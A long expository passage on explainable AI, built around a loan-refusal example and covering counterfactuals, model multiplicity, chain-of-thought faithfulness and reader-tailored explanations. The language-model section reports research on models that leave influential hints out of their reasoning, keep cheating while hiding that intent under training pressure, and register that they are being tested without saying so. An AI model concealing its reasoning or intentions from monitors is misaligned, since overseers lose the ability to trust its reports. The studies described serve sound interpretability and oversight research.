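| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for some input near the applicant's | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
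| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated chance of repayment is wrong for some input near the applicant's | A LIME weight with the wrong sign |

Only the top two levels concern the applicant's own decision, so only they give the lender a reason to reverse it. Most models make some mistakes, and a model can be wrong about a similar case but still correct about the applicant's.

A reader can use an explanation to find an error only by comparing it with some belief about how decisions ought to be made. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three such beliefs and illustrate them with models trained on 800 records from a German credit dataset.

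The first belief is that very similar people should get the same decision. One model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. If the two requests deserve the same answer, one of the model's answers is wrong, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal.

For the same applicant, LIME gave the size of the requested loan a positive weight, although most people would expect a larger request to reduce the chance of approval. If that expectation is right and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be wrong for some similar applicants. Those errors might not move any estimate across the approval threshold, in which case the decisions for all similar applicants would still be correct.

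The third belief is that certain facts are sufficient reason for a decision. Another model refused everyone with a low value for checking-account status and a loan lasting over 31.5 months. Someone might believe that applicants with good savings should be approved for loans that long. Ten people in the training data fit both rules, so the anchor and the belief can't both be right about them. The conflict proves that there is an error in similar cases, but not necessarily in the case of the person who asked.

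The request for 38 more came from a decision tree that the researchers deliberately let grow without limit. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. The theorems don't rely on that tree. In one counterexample, the only input is a number between 0 and 1 that equals the true chance of repayment, and the threshold for approval is one half. For low inputs, the model's estimate is double the true chance, so it correctly refuses someone at 0.2 but wrongly approves someone just above 0.25. The refused person can rightly call the two decisions inconsistent, but still has no claim to a loan.

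The lender's formula leaves the refused applicant in the same position. An employee with identical finances would have been approved, so the applicant might complain of unequal treatment. The lender may reply that debts lead to default more often among the self-employed, and if that is true, there is no error. Even if the applicant can prove it false, the counterfactual doesn't show whether the refusal was wrong, because it is true whichever formula is right. The applicant deserved 25 points and a loan if the right formula counts debt once for everybody, but if it counts debt twice for everybody, the employee deserved 10 points and the refusal stands.

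### Evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. A lender that retrains its model on the same data, with a different random starting point or other defensible settings, will get another model that predicts about as well overall but may treat some individuals differently. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. So a model drawn at random from this process has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

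P(wrong decision) ≥ min( share that approve, share that refuse ).

This gives the applicant a number about their own case. If a formula that subtracted 1.25 times everyone's debt predicted repayment as well as the lender's does, it would give the applicant 40 − 18.75 = 21.25 points, and the lender would need a reason to prefer its own formula. But the bound can never exceed one half, so disagreement between models is a reason to doubt a refusal, not proof that it was wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence that a decision was right, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

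It is uncertain how often disagreement between models will help anyone. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that researchers have observed it in credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that similarly accurate models of prisoners' reoffending agreed far more often than in the theoretical worst case. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers have rarely checked whether changing the model alters the outcome when a person makes the final decision.

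There are also several proposals for handling conflicts between models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that providers measure the conflict for each individual to identify the people affected. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* instead describes editing the models' predictions where they systematically disagree, after checking on fresh data that each edit improves them. Singh and Castillo give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the good models assigns, and found this an effective remedy for arbitrariness. A lender who did the same would approve the applicant because of the 30 favourable models, and would presumably have more defaults.

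Wrong input values are more decisive evidence. If the applicant had already repaid 5 of the 15 in debt on file, the corrected score would be 20, and the lender could uphold the refusal only by going against its own formula. If the true debt were 12, the score would be 16 and the error would not change the decision. To find out whether an error matters, applicants need to see the lender's data and run the model on corrected values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

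The last kind is evidence that the model never considered, such as a guarantor who has agreed to cover the applicant's loan. The refusal may be right given the inputs but wrong given the new fact. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that ideal predictors make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they have more information. As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of one half. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 94% of a group would repay. The lender approves everyone and is wrong about 6%. If new evidence splits the group into equal halves with repayment rates of 100% and 88%, the lender refuses the second half and is wrong about 44% of the whole group. More information would still reduce the lender's expected losses if the threshold reflects the cost of each kind of mistake, so the advice still holds. In practice, lenders seldom have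 a model that can weigh a guarantor's promise, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote judge counterfactuals more favourably, partly because they expect less of them. They distinguish evidence that should make the decision-maker reverse a decision from evidence that should trigger a review, and they count a decision as contestable if the person has the second kind. This distinction removes much of their disagreement with Freiesleben and colleagues. If a request for 38 more would have been approved, that doesn't prove the smaller request deserved approval, but any sensible bank would review its decision.

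The remaining disagreement is about discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside to study errors of prediction. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, the employer's model used race in this decision, so the error is in the decision itself and not in a nearby one. Huang and Grote think this counterfactual may be enough to challenge the decision, even if a smaller change to some other input would also have produced an interview. Other cases require more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after employers used a personality test. A counterfactual could have shown that he would have got an interview with a different test result, but he would also have had to show that his condition lowered the result and had little bearing on the work.

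The same applies to the refused applicant if a rule forbids lenders to penalise self-employment. The explanation "An employee with your finances would have been approved" then proves that the lender broke the rule, and the lender must decide again. The applicant could still be refused, because the lender could comply by doubling the debt figure it uses for every applicant.

However, the lender may never tell the applicant about this counterfactual. It can truthfully write instead that a debt of 10 would have brought approval, and defend that choice as the smallest change in money. Huang and Grote take the possibility seriously because the organisation that made the decision also selects the explanation, and anyone contesting the decision is its adversary. The same problem limits how well counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their records, the use that Wachter and colleagues emphasised.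 Without some guide, a person might have to check thousands of entries. An applicant who really owes 10 would spot the mistake at once in a letter about debt, but would learn nothing about it from a letter about income. Huang and Grote conclude that showing people their records is easier.

Sometimes a counterfactual reveals a pattern that is sound in general but doesn't apply to the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan man. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often leaves patients with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to argue that the model is probably wrong about him, but only if he knows the relevant medicine.

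Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, several times. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders provide similar what-if access. The refused applicant would need only one well-chosen question, about employment status. Discrimination can be harder to find. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With ten suspect yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to try. Unlimited questions would let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, so the organisation has to limit them. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers with legal and statistical knowledge to help people decide what to ask, and they accept that this makes counterfactuals cost much more than their advocates had hoped.

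## The reasons a language model gives in words

A lender could also give the application to a large language model, a program trained to continue text, and ask for a decision with reasons. The refused applicant would get an explanation in ordinary sentences, and nobody would have to pick a baseline or a distance. Suppose the model writes that the debts are high for the income, then recommends refusal. The applicant still can't tell whether the model would have approved an employee with the same finances.

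Explanations in words of a language model's answer can arise in three ways. Many models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before the answer. A model uses the text it has already written to produce what comes next, so the chain can affect the answer, and researchers can test whether it does by changing the chain. A user can also ask the model for its reasons after it has answered. Those reasons can't have influenced the answer, and they are accurate only if the model can somehow recover what produced it. Finally, researchers can train a second model to describe the first one's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text.

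Language models learn from text in which people justify themselves, so they can give plausible reasons for an output whether or not those reasons reflect how they produced it. Readers may trust the reasons either way because they are fluently written.

### Planting a hint

One way to catch an unfaithful chain of thought is to control part of what causes the answer. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and calculates

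faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switched answers).

For the loan, the hint could be a note in the file that a senior colleague expects a refusal.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the test to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a suggestion attributed to an expert could sway a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out an influential hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

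Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 exam questions with the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models mentioned a flattering appeal to someone's opinion 53.9% of the time, but a hint to stay consistent with an earlier answer only 35.5%. Three methods of deciding what counts as a mention, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

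Users often see a model's final answer but not its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models had picked the wrong option that the hint suggested, and searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases, such words appeared only in the reasoning; in 32.4%, in both; in 11.8%, in neither; and in 0.5%, only in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time, but in none of its 819 answers.

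The search was crude because it counted any use of the word "pattern" as mentioning a visual pattern and missed paraphrases. Some models may also have picked the wrong option without help from the hint. But these faults can't easily explain such a large gap between reasoning and answer. An applicant who receives only the final letter would miss whatever the model wrote before it.

### Deleting and corrupting steps

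Hint tests detect omissions, but they don't establish whether the steps a model does write affect its answer. Lanham and colleagues studied this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes into them and paraphrasing them. If a model gives the same answer with only half of its reasoning, the other half wasn't necessary for that answer. They found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied greatly from task to task.

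Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. They also compared accuracy with and without written reasoning, and distinguished three modes:

| Mode | Example | Gain in accuracy from writing reasoning | Deletions that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Nemotron-Ultra, school mathematics | 43 points | 89% |
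| Scaffolding | Kimi-K2.5, school mathematics | 94 points | 1% |
| Decorative | GPT-OSS-120B, judging film reviews | 6 points | 0.3% |

Kimi-K2.5 evidently needs to write something before it can solve these problems, but hardly any single sentence is necessary, perhaps because the sentences overlap. If the lender's model writes "self-employed, so count debt twice" and then "effective debt is 30", deleting the first sentence leaves the second, which still leads to refusal. The model can also reread the application. So if deleting a step doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

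Some of the high figures are doubtful for a different reason. Deleting a sentence of its reasoning changed the verdict of OpenAI's o4-mini on film reviews 88.3% of the time, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when they showed o4-mini only one of those sentences, it reproduced its verdict just 1.6% of the time. With two possible verdicts, a coin toss would reproduce it half the time. The model may often have given no usable verdict, which the test would count as a change.

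Instructions don't seem to help. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, deleting steps changed its answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% under ordinary instructions.

Corrupting a step avoids part of the problem with overlapping sentences. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) takes a question that the model answered correctly, alters one step of its reasoning, discards everything after that step, and makes the model continue from there. In the loan case, "effective debt is 30" might become "effective debt is 15". If the model then computes 40 − 15 = 25 and approves the loan, its answer depended on that step. If it still rejects the loan, it has corrected the mistake or ignored it.

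Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. Its normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. Jia and Mu had altered the arithmetic in the school problems but inserted false statements in the others, so they also tested the two kinds of error the other way round. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error, since altered arithmetic led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on harder calculations, while false statements did so only 6.5% of the time on school mathematics.

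A model may also settle on an answer before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activations from just before the reasoning began, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They then scored new questions by how closely their activations lined up with the difference between the two averages. For spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, a random "yes" case scored higher than a random "no" case at least 98% of the time, compared with only 69% to 88% for logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on logic, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 65.4% to 89.6%.

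When Cox and colleagues pushed the models' activations along that direction, the models often reversed their answers and invented premises to support the new ones. One model, for example, wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

A model can reach an answer early and still change it later. On questions about anachronisms, deleting the whole chain of thought changed at most a fifth of each model's answers, whereas replacing it with a misleading chain changed more than half. So when Gemma follows a corrupted step, that doesn't prove it needed its own reasoning to answer.

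### Judging which steps mattered

Someone who reads a chain of thought usually wants to know which steps decided the matter. In September 2026 Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared such judgements with measurements. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches its eventual answer if it continues from the text s, and let Q(s, a) be that probability once it has added the step a. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is

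A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

These probabilities are estimates made by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point. In one long solution to a geometry problem, a self-check raised the probability from about 52% to 94% because the model found a wrong sign in a coordinate. An earlier self-check in very similar words did not change the probability.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very likely changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in a set of mathematical solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, met this definition. The researchers then asked other language models to find those steps from the text alone. The best model's score was about one-ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

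Training the judges on examples helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. For these, 55% to 60% of the steps the judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. For correct solutions, the share was only 8% to 16%, against a ceiling of 72%. This may be partly because a wrong answer often appears abruptly in the last step, which is easy to spot.

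A step with zero advantage can still be part of the reasoning. If the lender's model always works out that 15 × 2 = 30, writing this down makes refusal no more likely, even though the answer depends on it. For the same reason, one of Du and colleagues' conclusions seems too strong. When Qwen3-1.7B used its extended reasoning mode, the share of solutions in which a correct answer was likely from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began its response. But the 50 continuations include all the reasoning still to come, so a model that reliably works out the answer as it writes would produce the same figure.

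### When incomplete reasoning is still useful

Young reports that Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's chain of thought can help people monitor it for dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't perfectly mirror the internal computation. Du and colleagues cite two other works from that year, one from the evaluation group METR, which note that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task.

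The experiments with harder problems support this. Gemma relied more on its written steps as problems became harder, and almost every solution to the hardest competition problems in Du and colleagues' data had at least one consequential step. In hint tests, by contrast, a model can follow the hint just by copying the suggested option. When Du and colleagues asked a model to judge people's accounts of everyday conflicts, adding a hint reduced the share of responses with a consequential step from 58% to 15%. The low rates from hint tests therefore probably understate how much a reader can learn from a model's reasoning about a hard problem.

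A chain of thought may not reveal discrimination. A model can prefer employees without working anything out, so its chain of thought could contain correct arithmetic about income and debt without mentioning the preference that changed the decision. Jia and Mu point out that even on hard problems, a mistaken step may have carried through to the answer before a monitor can intervene.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on its tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning. They therefore recommend against applying strong training pressure directly to written reasoning.

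Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers carries a similar risk. Chen and colleagues found that when such training increased models' use of hints, the models mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 experiment by Han and colleagues in which the training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points, but they also credit it with making o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 depend on their written steps. These findings could both be right, because a model can depend on every step it writes and still leave out what led it to write them. If self-employment leads the lender's model to write that the income is unreliable, that sentence may well cause the refusal, but the applicant won't learn that self-employment prompted it.

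### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation of one decision usually implies how the model would decide similar cases, and researchers can test this without editing the model's reasoning. They show the explanation to a predictor, which may be a person or another model, and ask how the first model would answer an altered question. Then they ask the first model that question. Suppose the lender's model refuses a self-employed applicant, and its explanation is that it followed the lender's formula, which counts debt twice only for the self-employed. The predictor should expect an employee with the same finances to get the loan. If the model refuses the employee too, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

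The researchers also need predictions from someone who has not seen the explanation. Anyone would guess that a much higher income helps, so the explanation gets credit only for improving on such guesses. A vague explanation, such as "We considered your overall circumstances", gives no basis for predicting the employee's result, so that result can't refute it. Like an anchor, an explanation therefore needs two figures, how often it yields a prediction and how often those predictions are right.

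According to Basu and Chakraborty, Hase and Potts (2026) have turned the test into a training method. The method rewards a chain of thought if a second model can use it to predict the first model's behaviour on altered inputs. This should make the reasoning more useful to readers, but may not make it faithful. A wrong account can still predict well when inputs are correlated, as in Rudin's example of a rule based on race that imitates a model based on age and criminal history.

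### What a model can report about itself

Prediction tests work equally well on reasons that a user requests after the decision, but such reasons have further problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes these problems for the case of asking a model whether it had taken a conversation for a test. The model rereads the whole conversation to answer, so it can combine clues that it had not combined earlier. A requested explanation could therefore be a sensible guess that an outsider would also make. The model may also answer dishonestly.

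Researchers can rule out guesses from the text by planting something that isn't in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations while asking it about its internal state. The models sometimes notice the addition and name the concept correctly. *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own neural activations* (Space Daily, 2026) reports that Claude Opus succeeded about one time in five, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The absence of false alarms suggests that these reports draw on the activations, but because the model misses about four injections in five, its failure to report an influence can't establish that there was none.

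In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* described which internal states Claude can report. For each word the model can write, the researchers looked for the pattern of activity that generally makes the model more likely to write it. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space. A pattern can be active even if the word never appears. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that the pattern for "counting" was active while Claude wrote out the numbers from one to five. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed an answer, so the patterns also affect what the model does.

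When asked what it is thinking about, Claude reports what is in the J-space but is less able to report other activity. Outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

The method looks for activity that a model can readily put into words, so Claude's ability to report what the method finds is not surprising. How much processing lies outside the J-space matters more to anyone relying on self-reports. Anthropic found that Claude mostly does not use the J-space to write fluently, apply grammar or recall simple facts. When the researchers blocked it, Claude still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities. If the lender's model penalises self-employment through some process outside the J-space, asking the model will probably not reveal the penalty.

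### Describing activations with a second model

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not depend on a model's answers about itself. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation from a single point in a text and describes it in a few short passages. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

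‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the two. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained. This is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Both copies first practise on summaries that another Claude model has written, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

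Several experiments suggest that the descriptions capture real information in the model's activations. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", the word the model later used to end the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and rebuilt the activation from both versions. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activations, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead in roughly half of the attempts.

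In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the reply began, as though the user were really a foreign speaker, so the researchers looked for and found training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

The descriptions can also mention things that the model leaves out of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude thought it was being tested in 16% of trials that checked whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check these figures against what the model represented, so they rewrote the questions of 11 tests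 to look more realistic. The signs became rarer or stayed equally common in every test.

In another experiment, an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

However, many of the individual statements in the descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked statements about the text that Opus 4.6 was reading. The text supported about 64% of those about its general theme, 28% of those that named a person or thing, and 24% of those about details. For instance, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more often true. No one can check statements about the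 model's internal reasoning this way, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more accurate.

A description can be false and still allow good reconstruction, because training rewards it only for helping the reconstructor. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "the applicant lives by the sea" whenever the lender's model counted debt twice. The reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for and rebuild the activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so a code that depends on the choice of words is unlikely. But "the applicant lives by the sea" would mean the same in French, so these tests can't rule out a code made of false statements.

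Descriptions can be mostly false and still support reconstruction, as experiments on the small model Qwen2.5-7B show. Researchers started one autoencoder from honest summaries and another from deliberately false ones. After training, they explained 70% and 68% of the variance, but only 7.6% and 0.7% of their statements were true of the text. Truth does make some difference to reconstruction. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests on Opus 4.6, deleting a true statement from a description generally did more harm than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual statements.

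The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence. In one test, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer is 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool as instructed, then reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which traces the internal steps behind an answer, confirmed that its own earlier answer had influenced the reply more than the tool's result had.

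## Fitting an explanation to the person who needs it

Attributions, counterfactuals and written reasons may all be correct for the same refused loan, but hardly anyone wants to read all of them. The explanation a reader needs depends on their question. The applicant may ask why the lender refused instead of approving, what would change the decision, or whether it was right. A regulator, or a suspicious applicant, may ask whether the same thing happens to other people. A good answer to one question can be useless for another. "Your debt counted double" explains the refusal, but it doesn't show whether the lender has the right debt figure or how many other people the rule affects.

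### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect from one another's explanations.

One finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, usually something they had expected. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and a good answer picks out a difference between them. The foil may be another outcome, another person or another time, so the refused applicant could be asking any of these questions:

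- *Why did you refuse me instead of approving me?* Because the doubled debt brought the score down to 10, and the lender requires 20.
- *Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour, an employee with the same income and debt?* Because debt counts only once for employees.
- *Why did you refuse me this year when you approved me last year, with the same income and debt?* Because the applicant has since left a job to become self-employed.

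The size of the debt helps answer the first question but not the second, because the neighbour owes just as much. If the applicant only asks "Why?", the lender has to guess the foil or ask for it. Miller warns against taking "Why?" on its own to mean "why this rather than anything else?", because a full answer would list every cause.

People also seldom expect the complete cause of an event. They settle on one or two causes, and their biases influence which ones. Miller adds that causes satisfy people better than statistics do. An applicant who hears that similar people often default will probably want to know why they default. But Miller reviewed explanations of particular events, so this finding doesn't carry over to regulators, who may want refusal rates most.

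Explanation is part of a conversation in which the explainer relies on beliefs about what the other person already knows, and those beliefs can be wrong. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes an analyst who interprets the evidence and passes on an account, which the recipient interprets through different assumptions. For example, a lender might use "debt" to mean everything the applicant owes, while the applicant thinks only of overdue bills.

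Some inputs are harder to understand than others. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a refusal that cites low "income" and low "character". Most people know what "income" means, but "character" could mean almost anything. The researchers worked with 1,440 participants to develop two short questionnaires that developers can use before building a model to find out which inputs an audience understands. The questionnaires record how well people think they understand an input, so applicants who misread "debt" could still rate it as easy to understand.

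### Meaningful and accurate

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2021), set out four principles for explainable AI systems:

- *Explanation.* The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes.
- *Meaningful.* The people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- *Explanation accuracy.* The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
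- *Knowledge limits.* The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

An explanation can be meaningful without being accurate, like the lender's letter about irregular self-employed income, which was easy to follow but false. The formula is perfectly accurate, yet it may mean nothing to someone who doesn't read algebra. Because only meaningfulness depends on the reader, a lender may change the wording and the selection of facts for different readers, but every version must accurately describe the same calculation. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) quotes Jonathon Phillips, who helped draft the principles, as saying that an explanation that satisfies an engineer might not work for someone with a different background.

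The fourth principle concerns cases where the system should give no answer. The lender's formula has no input for savings, so a retired person with large savings and no income would score zero. Even a clear and accurate explanation of that score would not fix the problem, which is that the formula is unsuitable for this applicant.

### Sorting readers by role or by knowledge

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people by their relation to the system. Creators build or own it. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors use those outputs to make decisions. Decision-subjects are affected by the decisions, data-subjects are the people whose records trained the model, and examiners audit the system. At a lender, the employee who meets the applicant is an operator, and the senior staff who decide what to do with each score are executors. Financial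 regulators and ombudsmen are examiners.

This scheme brings out needs that are easy to overlook. The model makes no decision about the past borrowers whose records trained it, but they may want to know how the lender uses their data. An examiner who investigates an old refusal needs the explanation the applicant got at the time. To test altered inputs, the examiner also needs the model to respond as it would have then, which can be expensive if the lender keeps updating it.

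Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, also start from roles. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists their five classes as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Langer and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether an explanation satisfies the interests and needs of the people in each class, which they think researchers often leave unclear. By that standard, a lender's letter succeeds only if it meets the recipient's interests and needs.

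Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that classifying people by role conflates what they know with what they want. Some schemes class both doctors and patients as "consumers" of a medical model, although the two need very different explanations. The paper describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge may be formal, as in textbooks; instrumental, as in using a tool; or personal, from experience. Each kind may concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the social setting. Needs include seven objectives, among them improving the model, justifying a decision to someone else and contesting a decision.

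Separating the two shows that lawyers and activists, as well as the applicant, may want to contest a refusal, and that people who know nothing about machine learning may be the best at spotting a mistake. A self-employed applicant may know, for instance, that most of the 15 on file is a bill a client will pay next week. Suresh and colleagues also consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it leaves out the social setting, such as how hard it is for former prisoners to find work.

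Their scheme describes people more accurately but is harder for a lender to use. It has nine combinations of knowledge and setting, each with seven possible objectives, which makes 63 cases. A lender knows who is an applicant and who is a regulator, but it seldom knows how much statistics an applicant has learned. Roles are therefore a sensible way to choose a first explanation, which the lender can adjust once the reader asks a question.

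In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) combine the approaches by giving each of four groups a typical level of knowledge and a goal. They rate people affected by decisions as low in both technical and subject knowledge, which would be a poor guess if the applicant were a self-employed accountant.

### One refusal, four explanations

The lender could write to the applicant:

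"We refused your application because you scored 10 and we require 20. You earn 40,000 and owe 15,000, and we count debt twice for self-employed people. We would have approved you if you had owed 10,000, or if you had been an employee with the same income and debt."

This letter keeps the figures that the applicant can check, one way to get the loan, and one comparison that might support a complaint. It leaves out how many people the rule affects and whether the lender has any evidence for that rule. The applicant may mistake the letter's third sentence for a promise.

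The loan officer has to act on the score and perhaps defend it in conversation. A note on the officer's screen might read: "Refuse, 10 points short. Confirm the debt first, because every 1,000 of error moves the score by 2 points. The score ignores savings and guarantors, so refer applicants who have either." The note omits the formula, so an officer with only the note can't tell the applicant why an employee would have got the loan. The officer may also assume that someone 10 points short is a much worse risk than someone 1 point short, since the note doesn't show how the chance of repayment changes with the score.

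A regulator needs the rule that applies to all applicants: "The formula subtracts debt once for employees and twice for the self-employed. At an income of 40,000, an employee can owe up to 20,000 and still get a loan, but a self-employed person can owe only 10,000." The lender would add refusal rates for both groups and the repayment records it uses to justify the difference. This version leaves out individual files, so a regulator could find the rule acceptable and conclude that this applicant's refusal was acceptable too, even if the debt on file was out of date.

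The engineer gets the formula, its version number, the values it received (income 40, debt 15, S = 1), the score and the threshold. With these, the engineer can rerun the calculation exactly. The explanation omits why the formula doubles the debt and what the inputs mean in the applicant's life. An engineer who gets 10 again may close the complaint because the program works as specified, even though the applicant objects to the specification itself.

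Dhar and colleagues recommend global methods for developers and auditors, and local ones for operators and the people affected by decisions. That is a reasonable start, but each of these four readers needs both kinds. The officer needs a local explanation of each case and also needs to know what the score leaves out in general. The regulator needs a global explanation, plus some individual cases to check that the lender follows its own rule. As for applicants, *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that people may expect to learn whether a system discriminates against certain groups, and an account of one decision can't fully answer that.

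Engineers need both kinds. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews with people at organisations that used explanation methods, found that engineers and data scientists were the main users of local explanations. They used these explanations to check models before release, and the organisations seldom showed them to the people affected.

### Turning attributions into prose

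Writing a separate text for each reader takes time, and developers now give much of this work to language models. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) propose ending an explanation system with a language model that rewrites technical results for people without technical training. In the simplest version, a program computes attributions such as SHAP values and puts them into a prompt with a description of the reader, and the language model writes a paragraph.

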